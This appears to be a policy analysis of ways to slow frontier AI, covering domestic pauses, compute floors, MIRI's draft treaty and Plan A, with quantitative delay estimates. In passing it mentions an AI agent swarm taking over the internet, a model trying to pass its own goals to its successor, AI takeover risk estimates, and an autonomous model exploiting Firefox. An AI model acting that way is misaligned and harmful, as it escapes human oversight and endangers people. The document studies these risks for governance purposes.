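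### How far the cases carry over to AI

AI's commercial value makes a voluntary pause much harder than it was in 1974. Berg and his colleagues were university scientists, and gene splicing had no customers. They and their competitors all gave up seven months of experiments, whereas an AI company that stopped alone would lose customers to its rivals. NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but no government agency has similar power over companies that raise billions from investors.

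Nuclear power had commercial value too, but its market was weakening just as governments tightened the rules. Demand for AI is strong, so a company could bear much higher costs before it gave up. Regulators could still impose costs on AI companies by making them wait, as they did with nuclear companies. AI developers spend heavily on chips that become outdated within a few years, and a data centre left idle while its owner waited for a licence would lose money even faster than an unfinished reactor.

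The small number of chip suppliers makes AI easier to restrict than biological weapons. Germs and fermenters are available in many countries, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Horinger from satellite images and public documents, and could see that builders had demolished villages to make room for it. Satellites can't reveal what the chips are computing, though, and smugglers have got 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips past the controls, even though the chips are a physical product with one main seller. The suppliers should remain dominant for some years, as Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia.

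Software is much easier to copy than a reactor. A country that wanted nuclear power after America stopped building it still had to train engineers and build plants, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model within hours of its release. Restrictions on chips can therefore slow the development of new models, but they can't recall open-weight models that are already out. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model's weights are already public, and export controls don't apply to copies on people's own computers.

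## How much time could one country buy by slowing its own companies?

The leading AI companies are American, so US limits on them could delay transformative AI, probably by between a few months and a little over a year. A much longer delay is unlikely because Chinese companies would eventually catch up.

### From an open letter to a draft law

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no major company did. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

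The idea came back in July 2026 with the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Earlier that summer, US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. That suspension kept finished models from customers, whereas the letter was about how fast companies were building the next ones.

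Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared, after the attack on Hugging Face, that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

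Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. President Trump opposed the idea, as did David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI.

In November, Amodei outlined a possible law. He wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, along with slower progress at the frontier overall. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to a Reuters report that Parekh summarises. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

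Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of such a law. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. His term ends in January 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder.

### Has any company slowed down?

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company delaying its own training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. The delay is at least six weeks and is meant to let the company improve its security safeguards first, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

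Neither step is likely to delay transformative AI by much. Pretraining is only one stage of development, and Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models in the meantime. By Gan's formula, even a six-week halt to all of the company's capability research at the start of takeoff would have delayed its reaching top-expert-dominating AI by only about two weeks.

The 14-day wait would add about three weeks to a whole takeoff, because Gan's tenfold rise in research productivity is a little over three doublings and the wait adds about a week to each. The same formula gives a delay of 2.6 months for a 60-day wait and 3.5 months for a 90-day wait. Amodei hopes slowing down could gain "an extra year or two", so most of that time would have to come from other parts of his plan.

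A single company that slows down while its rivals carry on delays transformative AI even less, because a rival can finish first. If Anthropic is a month ahead of OpenAI and delays its work by six weeks, transformative AI arrives only a month later.

No published measurement shows a slowdown at any frontier company since the letter. The available evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it made that assessment before Anthropic announced its delay. A six-week delay would also be hard to detect.

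### A pause

The AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to slow its frontier companies. It would start with the simplest and move on to those that work better but are harder to run. The delays below are to the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI and come from Gan's model, in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Each rule takes effect when the Automated Coder arrives, unless stated otherwise.

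The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Auditors would then only need to check that no other work was running.

Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating and storing training data and by making existing models cheaper to run. They would also have more chips when it ended, which is why a year-long pause at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

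A pause causes a longer delay if it starts later in takeoff. By month 15, the company is about halfway through the capability range, so less of the work remains to be done with the extra chips. A year-long pause starting then delays the end of takeoff by 10.6 months. But Amodei's objection applies at either date, because a rival can use the whole year.

### Compute floors

The second option is to reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.

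A company could try to use its customers to do research. It might pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or it might train on records of how customers use its products. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. Auditors with wide internal access would check that the customers were real. If the penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

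Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish it, so a company that used its safety compute for capability research would be funding work that every competitor could use. But publishing everything would reveal how the company's best models work, so it might do its safety research on less realistic ones. The project would therefore allow some exceptions, and would start by requiring companies to reserve at least about 5% of their compute for safety, rising to 25% once the arrangement worked.

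If 5% of compute is left for capability research, Gan's formula gives a delay of 15 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which raises the effective share to 10% and cuts the delay to about 10 months. Research is more sensitive to lost compute in the group's own model than in Gan's, so the group's model would probably give a longer delay.

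### Older models for research

The third option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This is a much longer version of Amodei's speed limit. To enforce it, auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice.

Exceptions would be a weak point. Companies would want to use new models for safety research and monitoring, and could pass off capability work as either. The law would also have to define when a model finishes training, since a company might keep updating an old one.

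Gan's equations give a delay of about 7.5 months for this rule. Delaying the end of takeoff by a year would require the lag to be 21 months.

The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, because it would do little harm if they are right. This holds if old models are nearly as useful for research as new ones, but a long takeoff alone doesn't make the rule harmless. When Gan doubled the length of takeoff to 36 months and kept the tenfold gain in research productivity, a 22-month lag still caused a year's delay.

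### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option limits risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach about 40% after 17 months, compared with 75% at full speed in the AI Futures Project's example.

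A ceiling would let a company move quickly if it could show that this was safe. It would also reward measures that don't count under the other rules, such as withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. But a ceiling depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor is harder to abuse because auditors can count chips.

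The delay is unpredictable because it depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets a ceiling of about 1.6% a month per company, which causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's example implies. The delay grows to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. No government is likely to tolerate the longer delays while a rival keeps developing AI.

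| Option | What companies must do | Main weakness | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause | Use all compute for outside customers | Companies restart with more chips and stored data | 5 months if it starts with takeoff, 11 if it starts at month 15 |
| Compute floors | Leave 5% of compute for capability research | Safety research can also improve capabilities | 10 to 15 months |
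| Nine-month lag | Use only older models for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research | 7.5 months |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk below a monthly limit | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure | 12 to 52 months, depending on safety research |

These delay estimates assume the rules stay in force. If the government dropped the 5% limit after a year, companies would return to full speed with four times as many chips as at the start. They would reach top-expert-dominating AI only 3.7 months late, too little to count as a material delay. All the figures also rely on Gan's assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months. If compute grew more slowly, a temporary rule would have a more lasting effect.

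### How long would China take to catch up?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese companies by four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and Chinese companies would have less left to copy as they got closer.

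Gan models this with a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so its contribution shrinks as the gap does. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

$$\frac{\text{catch-up time}}{\text{lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

where *u* is the contribution of diffusion divided by that of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. For a six-month lead to become a 12-month catch-up time, *u* has to be about 3.9. Diffusion would then supply 80% of China's progress. If diffusion ended the moment American companies stopped, China would need about 30 months to close the gap alone. If it never weakened, China would need six.

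Gan inferred the 80% from the AI Futures Project's two estimates, which are judgments, and nobody has measured it. With the same one-year catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of China's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

The one-year estimate also seems to underrate Chinese research. In Gan's full calibration, the follower does research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Yet China has received about 14% as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. If China did research as fast as that compute would allow, the cases Gan reports imply that it would catch up in about eight months. The lead may also be shorter than six months. On public models it was recently about three months, and at Gan's ratio of two to one, China could close that gap in six months.

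American companies could gain some time by protecting their work better. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens China's catch-up time from 12 months to 15. Slowing China's own research by a quarter, for example with tighter chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

The AI Futures Project adds that racing ahead could shorten the American lead over China. American companies can't yet keep out a determined government, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after they build it. If the companies slowed down and improved their security first, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

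### Slowing down without stopping

A leading country that slows its AI research can stay ahead for longer than one that stops it. In Gan's calibration, if American companies used 5% of their compute for capability research throughout takeoff, they would finish 15 months late but keep a lead that would always take China at least 4.5 months to close. If they used only 0.85%, they would finish 29 months late, just as China caught up.

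Those results depend on how weak Chinese research is in the calibration. A leader that advances more slowly than the follower's own research eventually loses its lead, unless it reaches the end of takeoff first. If Chinese research were as fast as China's share of chips suggests, American companies would need to devote about 7% of their compute to capability research to be sure of staying ahead, and the delay would be about 13 months. That fits the AI Futures Project's conclusion that domestic pacing can buy "at most a year or so".

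The AI Futures Project thinks China could follow the American example and slow down too, because it also wants safe development. The American slowdown could then last longer than a year, but the government couldn't count on this when it passed the law.

### Rules that let a rival draw level

Some domestic rules could increase global risk even if they made American companies safer. Gan compared several of them in a scenario where China races at full speed. If the US also races, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A risk ceiling raises it to 97% and a 21-month lag on research models to 87%, while the 5% compute floors lower it to 41%.

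The difference comes from when each rule slows American companies. The ceiling and the lag slow them mostly near the end of takeoff, when models are most capable. Chinese companies then nearly catch up, and both countries run very dangerous systems at the same time. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period. They also lead to more safety research, which accounts for much of their advantage.

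The levels of risk in these results are not forecasts, because Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance of catastrophe in an American takeoff, while surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%. The ranking is more informative, but it depends on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% under both the race and the ceiling, 97% under the lag and 86% under the floors. The ceiling and the lag then no longer raise the risk above that of the race, but they hardly reduce it.

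Under the ceiling, the American lead shrinks until China could close it in six weeks. The US government would then be under great pressure to abandon the ceiling, and doing so would eliminate much of the delay.

### Competition between companies at home

American companies also race one another, and how many there are may affect how fast they go. In economic models of AI races, each competitor takes its rivals' choices into account. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, presents one such model.

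A close rival could make a company hurry. Suppose a finished system would earn $10 billion a month, and being first is worth $600 billion. A company without rivals would lose $10 billion by waiting a month to run more tests, and it might well accept that. A company with a close rival would lose the same $10 billion, but if the delay also raised the rival's chance of finishing first by 10 percentage points, its expected loss would be $60 billion higher, and it probably wouldn't wait.

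A government might slow AI by reducing competition, either by letting companies merge or by combining their work in one national project, but both would also pool the companies' chips. If three equal companies merged and still used half their compute for capability research, an 18-month takeoff would shorten to 12.5 months under Gan's formula. The merged company would have to cut that share to about 17% to match the old pace, so consolidation slows AI only if less competition leads the company to cut it further. A national project racing China might use a larger share.

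A law that binds every company reduces the competitive pressure without requiring a merger. No company falls behind its rivals by waiting 90 days if they have to wait too.

### Antitrust

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or innovation. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. That support could include a waiver protecting the companies from antitrust suits.

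Companies could abuse such waivers. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as joint research on a public problem, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies allowed to discuss the pace of research could likewise delay a rival's product, or a safety method that was expensive to adopt, and claim they were being cautious.

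An antitrust waiver can be narrow, however. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An AI waiver could cover only agreements on the share of compute spent on capability research, require officials to attend every meeting, and expire after a year.

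A law that slows every company avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute don't need an agreement with one another. An antitrust waiver matters mainly if Congress fails to pass such a law. Voluntary agreements can begin sooner, but any company can leave one when it falls behind, so the delay would probably be shorter.

### Regulatory capture

Critics also suspect that the companies asking for limits would benefit from them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation, which means shaping rules to suit the companies those rules are supposed to restrain.

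Compute floors could help a leading company stay ahead. If one company has twice as many chips as another, a 5% limit leaves it with twice as much compute for research, so the smaller company has little chance of overtaking it. A start-up with few customers might not be able to use 70% of its compute to serve them and would have to leave chips idle. The law could exempt small companies, but a large one might then move its research into a subsidiary or a partner firm.

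Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wants independent evaluators to check what companies do. Neither point fully addresses Karpf's complaint about who writes the rules. A legislature could adopt Anthropic's idea of a limit but set the numbers itself, using evidence from smaller companies and outside researchers.

Companies could shorten the delay by steering lawmakers towards limits that they could meet without slowing down much. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the 14-day wait and the later training run to cost it a great deal. But the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would slow the company several times as much as the 14 days it has adopted, which is some evidence that he is not asking only for limits that would do it no harm.

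## How much time could an international agreement buy?

An agreement that slowed both American and Chinese companies could delay superintelligence by several years, and perhaps by more than a decade. The delay would depend on how well the agreement restrained algorithmic progress and how long governments kept it in force. A slowdown by American companies alone can last only about a year before Chinese companies catch up.

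Other countries matter too, though less. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that an American pause would gain about six months. They think a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before a company elsewhere caught up, so they want a worldwide ban.

### MIRI's draft agreement

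Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, and a technical body would track chips and inspect data centres.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the limits on training:

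- Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body can pause them.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations for post-training, which improves a model after its main training.

These limits are far below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. Training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, and even DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

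Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Smaller groups could stay where they are. If each chip performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take four years to reach the main training limit of 10^24 operations, but less than five months to reach the post-training limit of 10^23. This rule would therefore make the main training limit hard to break in secret, but give much less protection against illicit post-training.

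The most unusual part of the draft is a ban on research into more efficient AI chips and into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, and that governments could therefore keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

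Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately, but they describe several ways it could fail. A country outside the agreement could build superintelligence, or a member could do so in secret. Researchers could find a new approach that needs far less compute. And because the draft allows existing chips to be kept, a country that openly quit could quickly start racing again.

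Governments could also act too late. The draft mainly controls training, so it assumes that nobody has yet trained a model that can automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would be much more intrusive. This problem has become more pressing since 2025 because AI has measurably sped up progress at Anthropic.

### How better algorithms wear down a cap

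A fixed cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose that training an Automated Coder would take 10^27 operations today, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The time until it fits under the cap is

$$t = \frac{\log(C/T)}{\log a}$$

where *C* is the compute needed today, *T* is the cap, and *a* is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall each year, which gives 6.3 years. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, an Automated Coder would fit under the cap after three years.

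Regulators could lower the cap. If they lowered it as fast as algorithms improved, an Automated Coder would never fit under it. But they would also have to lower the limit on the size of any group of chips kept outside monitored sites. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the power of most home computers, so the limit would fall to the power of a home computer in roughly four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

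| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until an Automated Coder fits under a fixed cap | Years until a falling chip limit reaches home computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 26 | 15 to 19 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| 50-fold | 1.8 | 1.0 to 1.3 |

The first row is a guess at what a successful research ban might achieve. Without such a ban, neither a fixed nor a falling cap comes close to the decades of delay that MIRI wants. The other rows may underestimate the delay, though, because algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a strict cap.

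Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A similar invention could leave regulators little time to lower the cap.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments block any training run above a set amount of compute. Manufacturers would build limits into the chips, a global registry would record who owns them, and governments would control exports and production. The paper discusses how to choose a new threshold but does not estimate how much delay the system would cause.

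Under this system, a panel of experts would meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a model had matched an earlier level of performance with less compute. This ties the threshold to evidence, but the panel would always be reacting to models that already exist. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and the panel met annually, the threshold would be ten times too high by each meeting. MIRI's draft allows a faster response, since the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, while the council decided whether to approve the change.

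### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would allow much more AI than MIRI's draft. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and gives the plan a 5 to 20% chance of happening in some form. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the plan in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

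Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes the main stages:

1. **Control of chips, from 2029.** The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. Training stops temporarily at the start.
2. **A rising ceiling, in the early 2030s.** Companies train more capable models, but only up to a limit that both countries raise together. They have to publish their research.
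3. **A long pause, from the mid-2030s.** Both countries stop at top-expert-dominating AI. Huge numbers of these systems then work on making superintelligence safe, inside data centres that they can't escape.
4. **Handover, around 2040.** Once people are confident that the systems share human values, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

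Plan A aims to have most progress come from extra chips rather than better algorithms, because governments can count chips but can't take back an idea once it has spread. Compulsory publication is meant to slow algorithmic progress, since a company has less reason to look for a better algorithm if its rivals can copy it at once. But researchers like to publish, so the rule might attract more of them. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

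Alexander gives several reasons to aim for a delay of a decade or two instead of a longer one. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might build a dangerous system in a little over ten years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university could train one. Kokotajlo would, however, let the pause continue past 2040 if nobody had solved the safety problems by then.

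The ten-year delay applies only to superintelligence. Under Plan A, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in the mid-2030s, perhaps five years later than it would have without a deal. The economy changes even sooner, growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033 in the scenario. If transformative AI is defined by its economic effect, Plan A delays it by only two or three years. MIRI's draft would delay all of these milestones because it would stop AI development before AI can automate research.

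The scenario's starting date now looks late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, just before the scenario's deal. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. If they are right, the two countries would have to agree sooner, or pause at a more dangerous level of capability than the plan intends. But if superintelligence wouldn't arrive before 2040 anyway, the plan would not delay it. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose the plan.

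The deal might also fail early. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the scenario's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the deal would work properly for an average of about 7.3 of its first ten years. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on, so this estimate applies only if the two governments have already signed.

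### Restricting the supply of chips

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a variant that restricts chip supply but lets algorithms keep improving. The commenter thinks that in many cases this would buy 15 to 30 years on its own, but gives no calculation.

The claim is possible, but only if algorithms depend heavily on compute. Suppose a milestone is two years away, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving tenfold. The milestone then requires a 2,500-fold gain. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept their pace, they would supply that gain in 3.4 years, so the delay would be only 1.4 years. If growing compute is responsible for part of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the delay is longer:

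| Share of algorithmic progress that needs growing compute | Algorithmic progress after the freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold a year | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 3.2-fold a year | 4.8 years |
| 80% | 1.6-fold a year | 15 years |
| 90% | 1.3-fold a year | 32 years |

Another commenter puts the share at about 90%, which would support the claim, but nobody has measured it. A large cut in compute would slow progress more than the freeze in this example, so the commenter's variant could reach 15 years even if the share were somewhat lower.

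Governments could go further and dismantle the industry that makes the chips. A third commenter suggests destroying the factories, their equipment and much of the existing stock of chips. The commenter estimates that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they left this measure out of their draft to keep it politically realistic.

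One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of data centres, but possibly a large one in a world with hardly any.

| Design | What it restricts | AI it allows in the meantime | Delay claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and research on general-purpose AI | Existing models and narrow AI | Potentially decades |
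| Compute Pause Button | Training above a threshold that experts revise | Whatever fits under the threshold | No figure |
| Plan A | Capability and algorithms, with chips in inspected sites | Top-expert-dominating AI by the mid-2030s | 10 years for superintelligence |
| Restricted chip supply | The number of chips | Whatever better algorithms make possible | 15 to 30 years, according to one commenter |
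| Dismantled chip industry | Chip factories, their equipment and many existing chips | Whatever the remaining chips can run | 10 to 20 years even after a collapse |

### Rapid progress after an agreement ends

Plan A would hold back software while the number of chips kept growing, so it would create a very large compute overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's own growth rates to estimate that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040.

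The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes takeoff about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, takeoff would be 25 times faster than in 2030, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, takeoff would be roughly 600 times faster than in 2030 and take less than a day.

The 2040 figure is doubtful because it applies an estimate for one tenfold increase four times. In Gan's formula, speed rises with the square root of compute, so four tenfold increases would make takeoff 100 times faster, and it would last almost four days. Kokotajlo himself describes an overhang of one or perhaps two tenfold steps. But even the slowest of these takeoffs would leave governments much less time to react than they would have without a deal.

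The overhang would cancel only part of the delay. Suppose the agreement begins just before a 12-month takeoff and collapses after three years, and the overhang shortens the takeoff to two weeks. Superintelligence then arrives a little over three years after the agreement began, rather than one year, so the delay is still about two years. The faster takeoff can't reduce the delay by more than the length of the original takeoff. But the overhang could also shorten the delay by making the agreement less stable, because a country that feared a two-week takeoff by its rival would be tempted to start first.

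The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a remedy. American companies would build their new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy or disable the compute built since the deal began, so takeoff would be no faster than before.

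Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. It might have only days to act. To stop its rival from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then might make up most of both countries' physical economies. Letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval might help, but then a false alarm could be catastrophic. Finding places to put the data centres could also be hard. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres so that they would be easy to attack.

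Forethought tentatively favours freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. That would prevent the overhang in chips, and governments could still add more chips later, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be very hard. The drawback is that better software leaks to secret projects and weakens any cap on compute. Forethought also thinks that adding compute is probably the safer way to improve AI, because developers can then use larger models whose reasoning people can read.

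### When to lift the limits

The rule for ending an agreement can determine how long the delay lasts. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have spent years solving safety problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a carefully monitored global project to continue development. They leave the details open, and governments could disagree for a long time about whether the conditions had been met.

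In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Most of them instead set out what happens when one country wants to leave.

Finke rated possible conditions by how accurately they would show that the danger had passed, how easily governments could verify them, and how much freedom they would leave each country. The ratings are Finke's own judgments.

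| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events that let one country leave | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI accidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Ending the limits on a fixed date is simple, but companies could spend the time until then preparing to race. If lifting the limits depended instead on the accident record, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. A good record with today's models is also weak evidence about the safety of more capable ones.

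Progress in preparedness would be the most accurate condition, but nobody knows how to define it. One possible requirement is a capable model that testers can't trick into producing harmful output. In one open challenge that Finke describes, several testers defeated the system on all ten test cases within five days.

Finke therefore recommends giving the agreement an initial term of five years and creating an organisation to work out better conditions during that time. If governments couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to finish a frontier data centre. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members could take steps to stop the departing country from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

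A five-year agreement could delay AI by less than five years. Finke assumes a cap on training compute and accepts that better algorithms and data would keep improving AI under the cap. If the Automated Coder were otherwise one year away, a cap at today's level would delay it by only about eight months, using Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress. Even if half of that progress depended on growing compute, the Automated Coder would arrive after 3.4 years, before the organisation's proposals were due.

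## Can an agreement hold between governments that distrust each other?

An agreement can hold without trust if each government would probably catch the other cheating early enough to respond. In Gan's model of two rivals, a pause holds for about 19 months under the main assumptions. But those assumptions are guesses, and most technical methods for checking how AI chips are being used are still in development.

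### The temptation to cheat

Suppose the United States and China can each either pause frontier AI or keep advancing. Gan gives the four possible outcomes these values:

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses | 2.5 for each | 0.6 for the United States, 3.2 for China |
| The United States advances | 3.2 for the United States, 0.6 for China | 1.0 for each |

In these values, surviving is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries split the 4 equally if both pause or both race, so surviving either outcome is worth 3 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

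Both countries prefer the joint pause to the race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing gives a country a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without any checks both countries race.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes him but argues that talks require only self-interest on both sides, not trust. For example, a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

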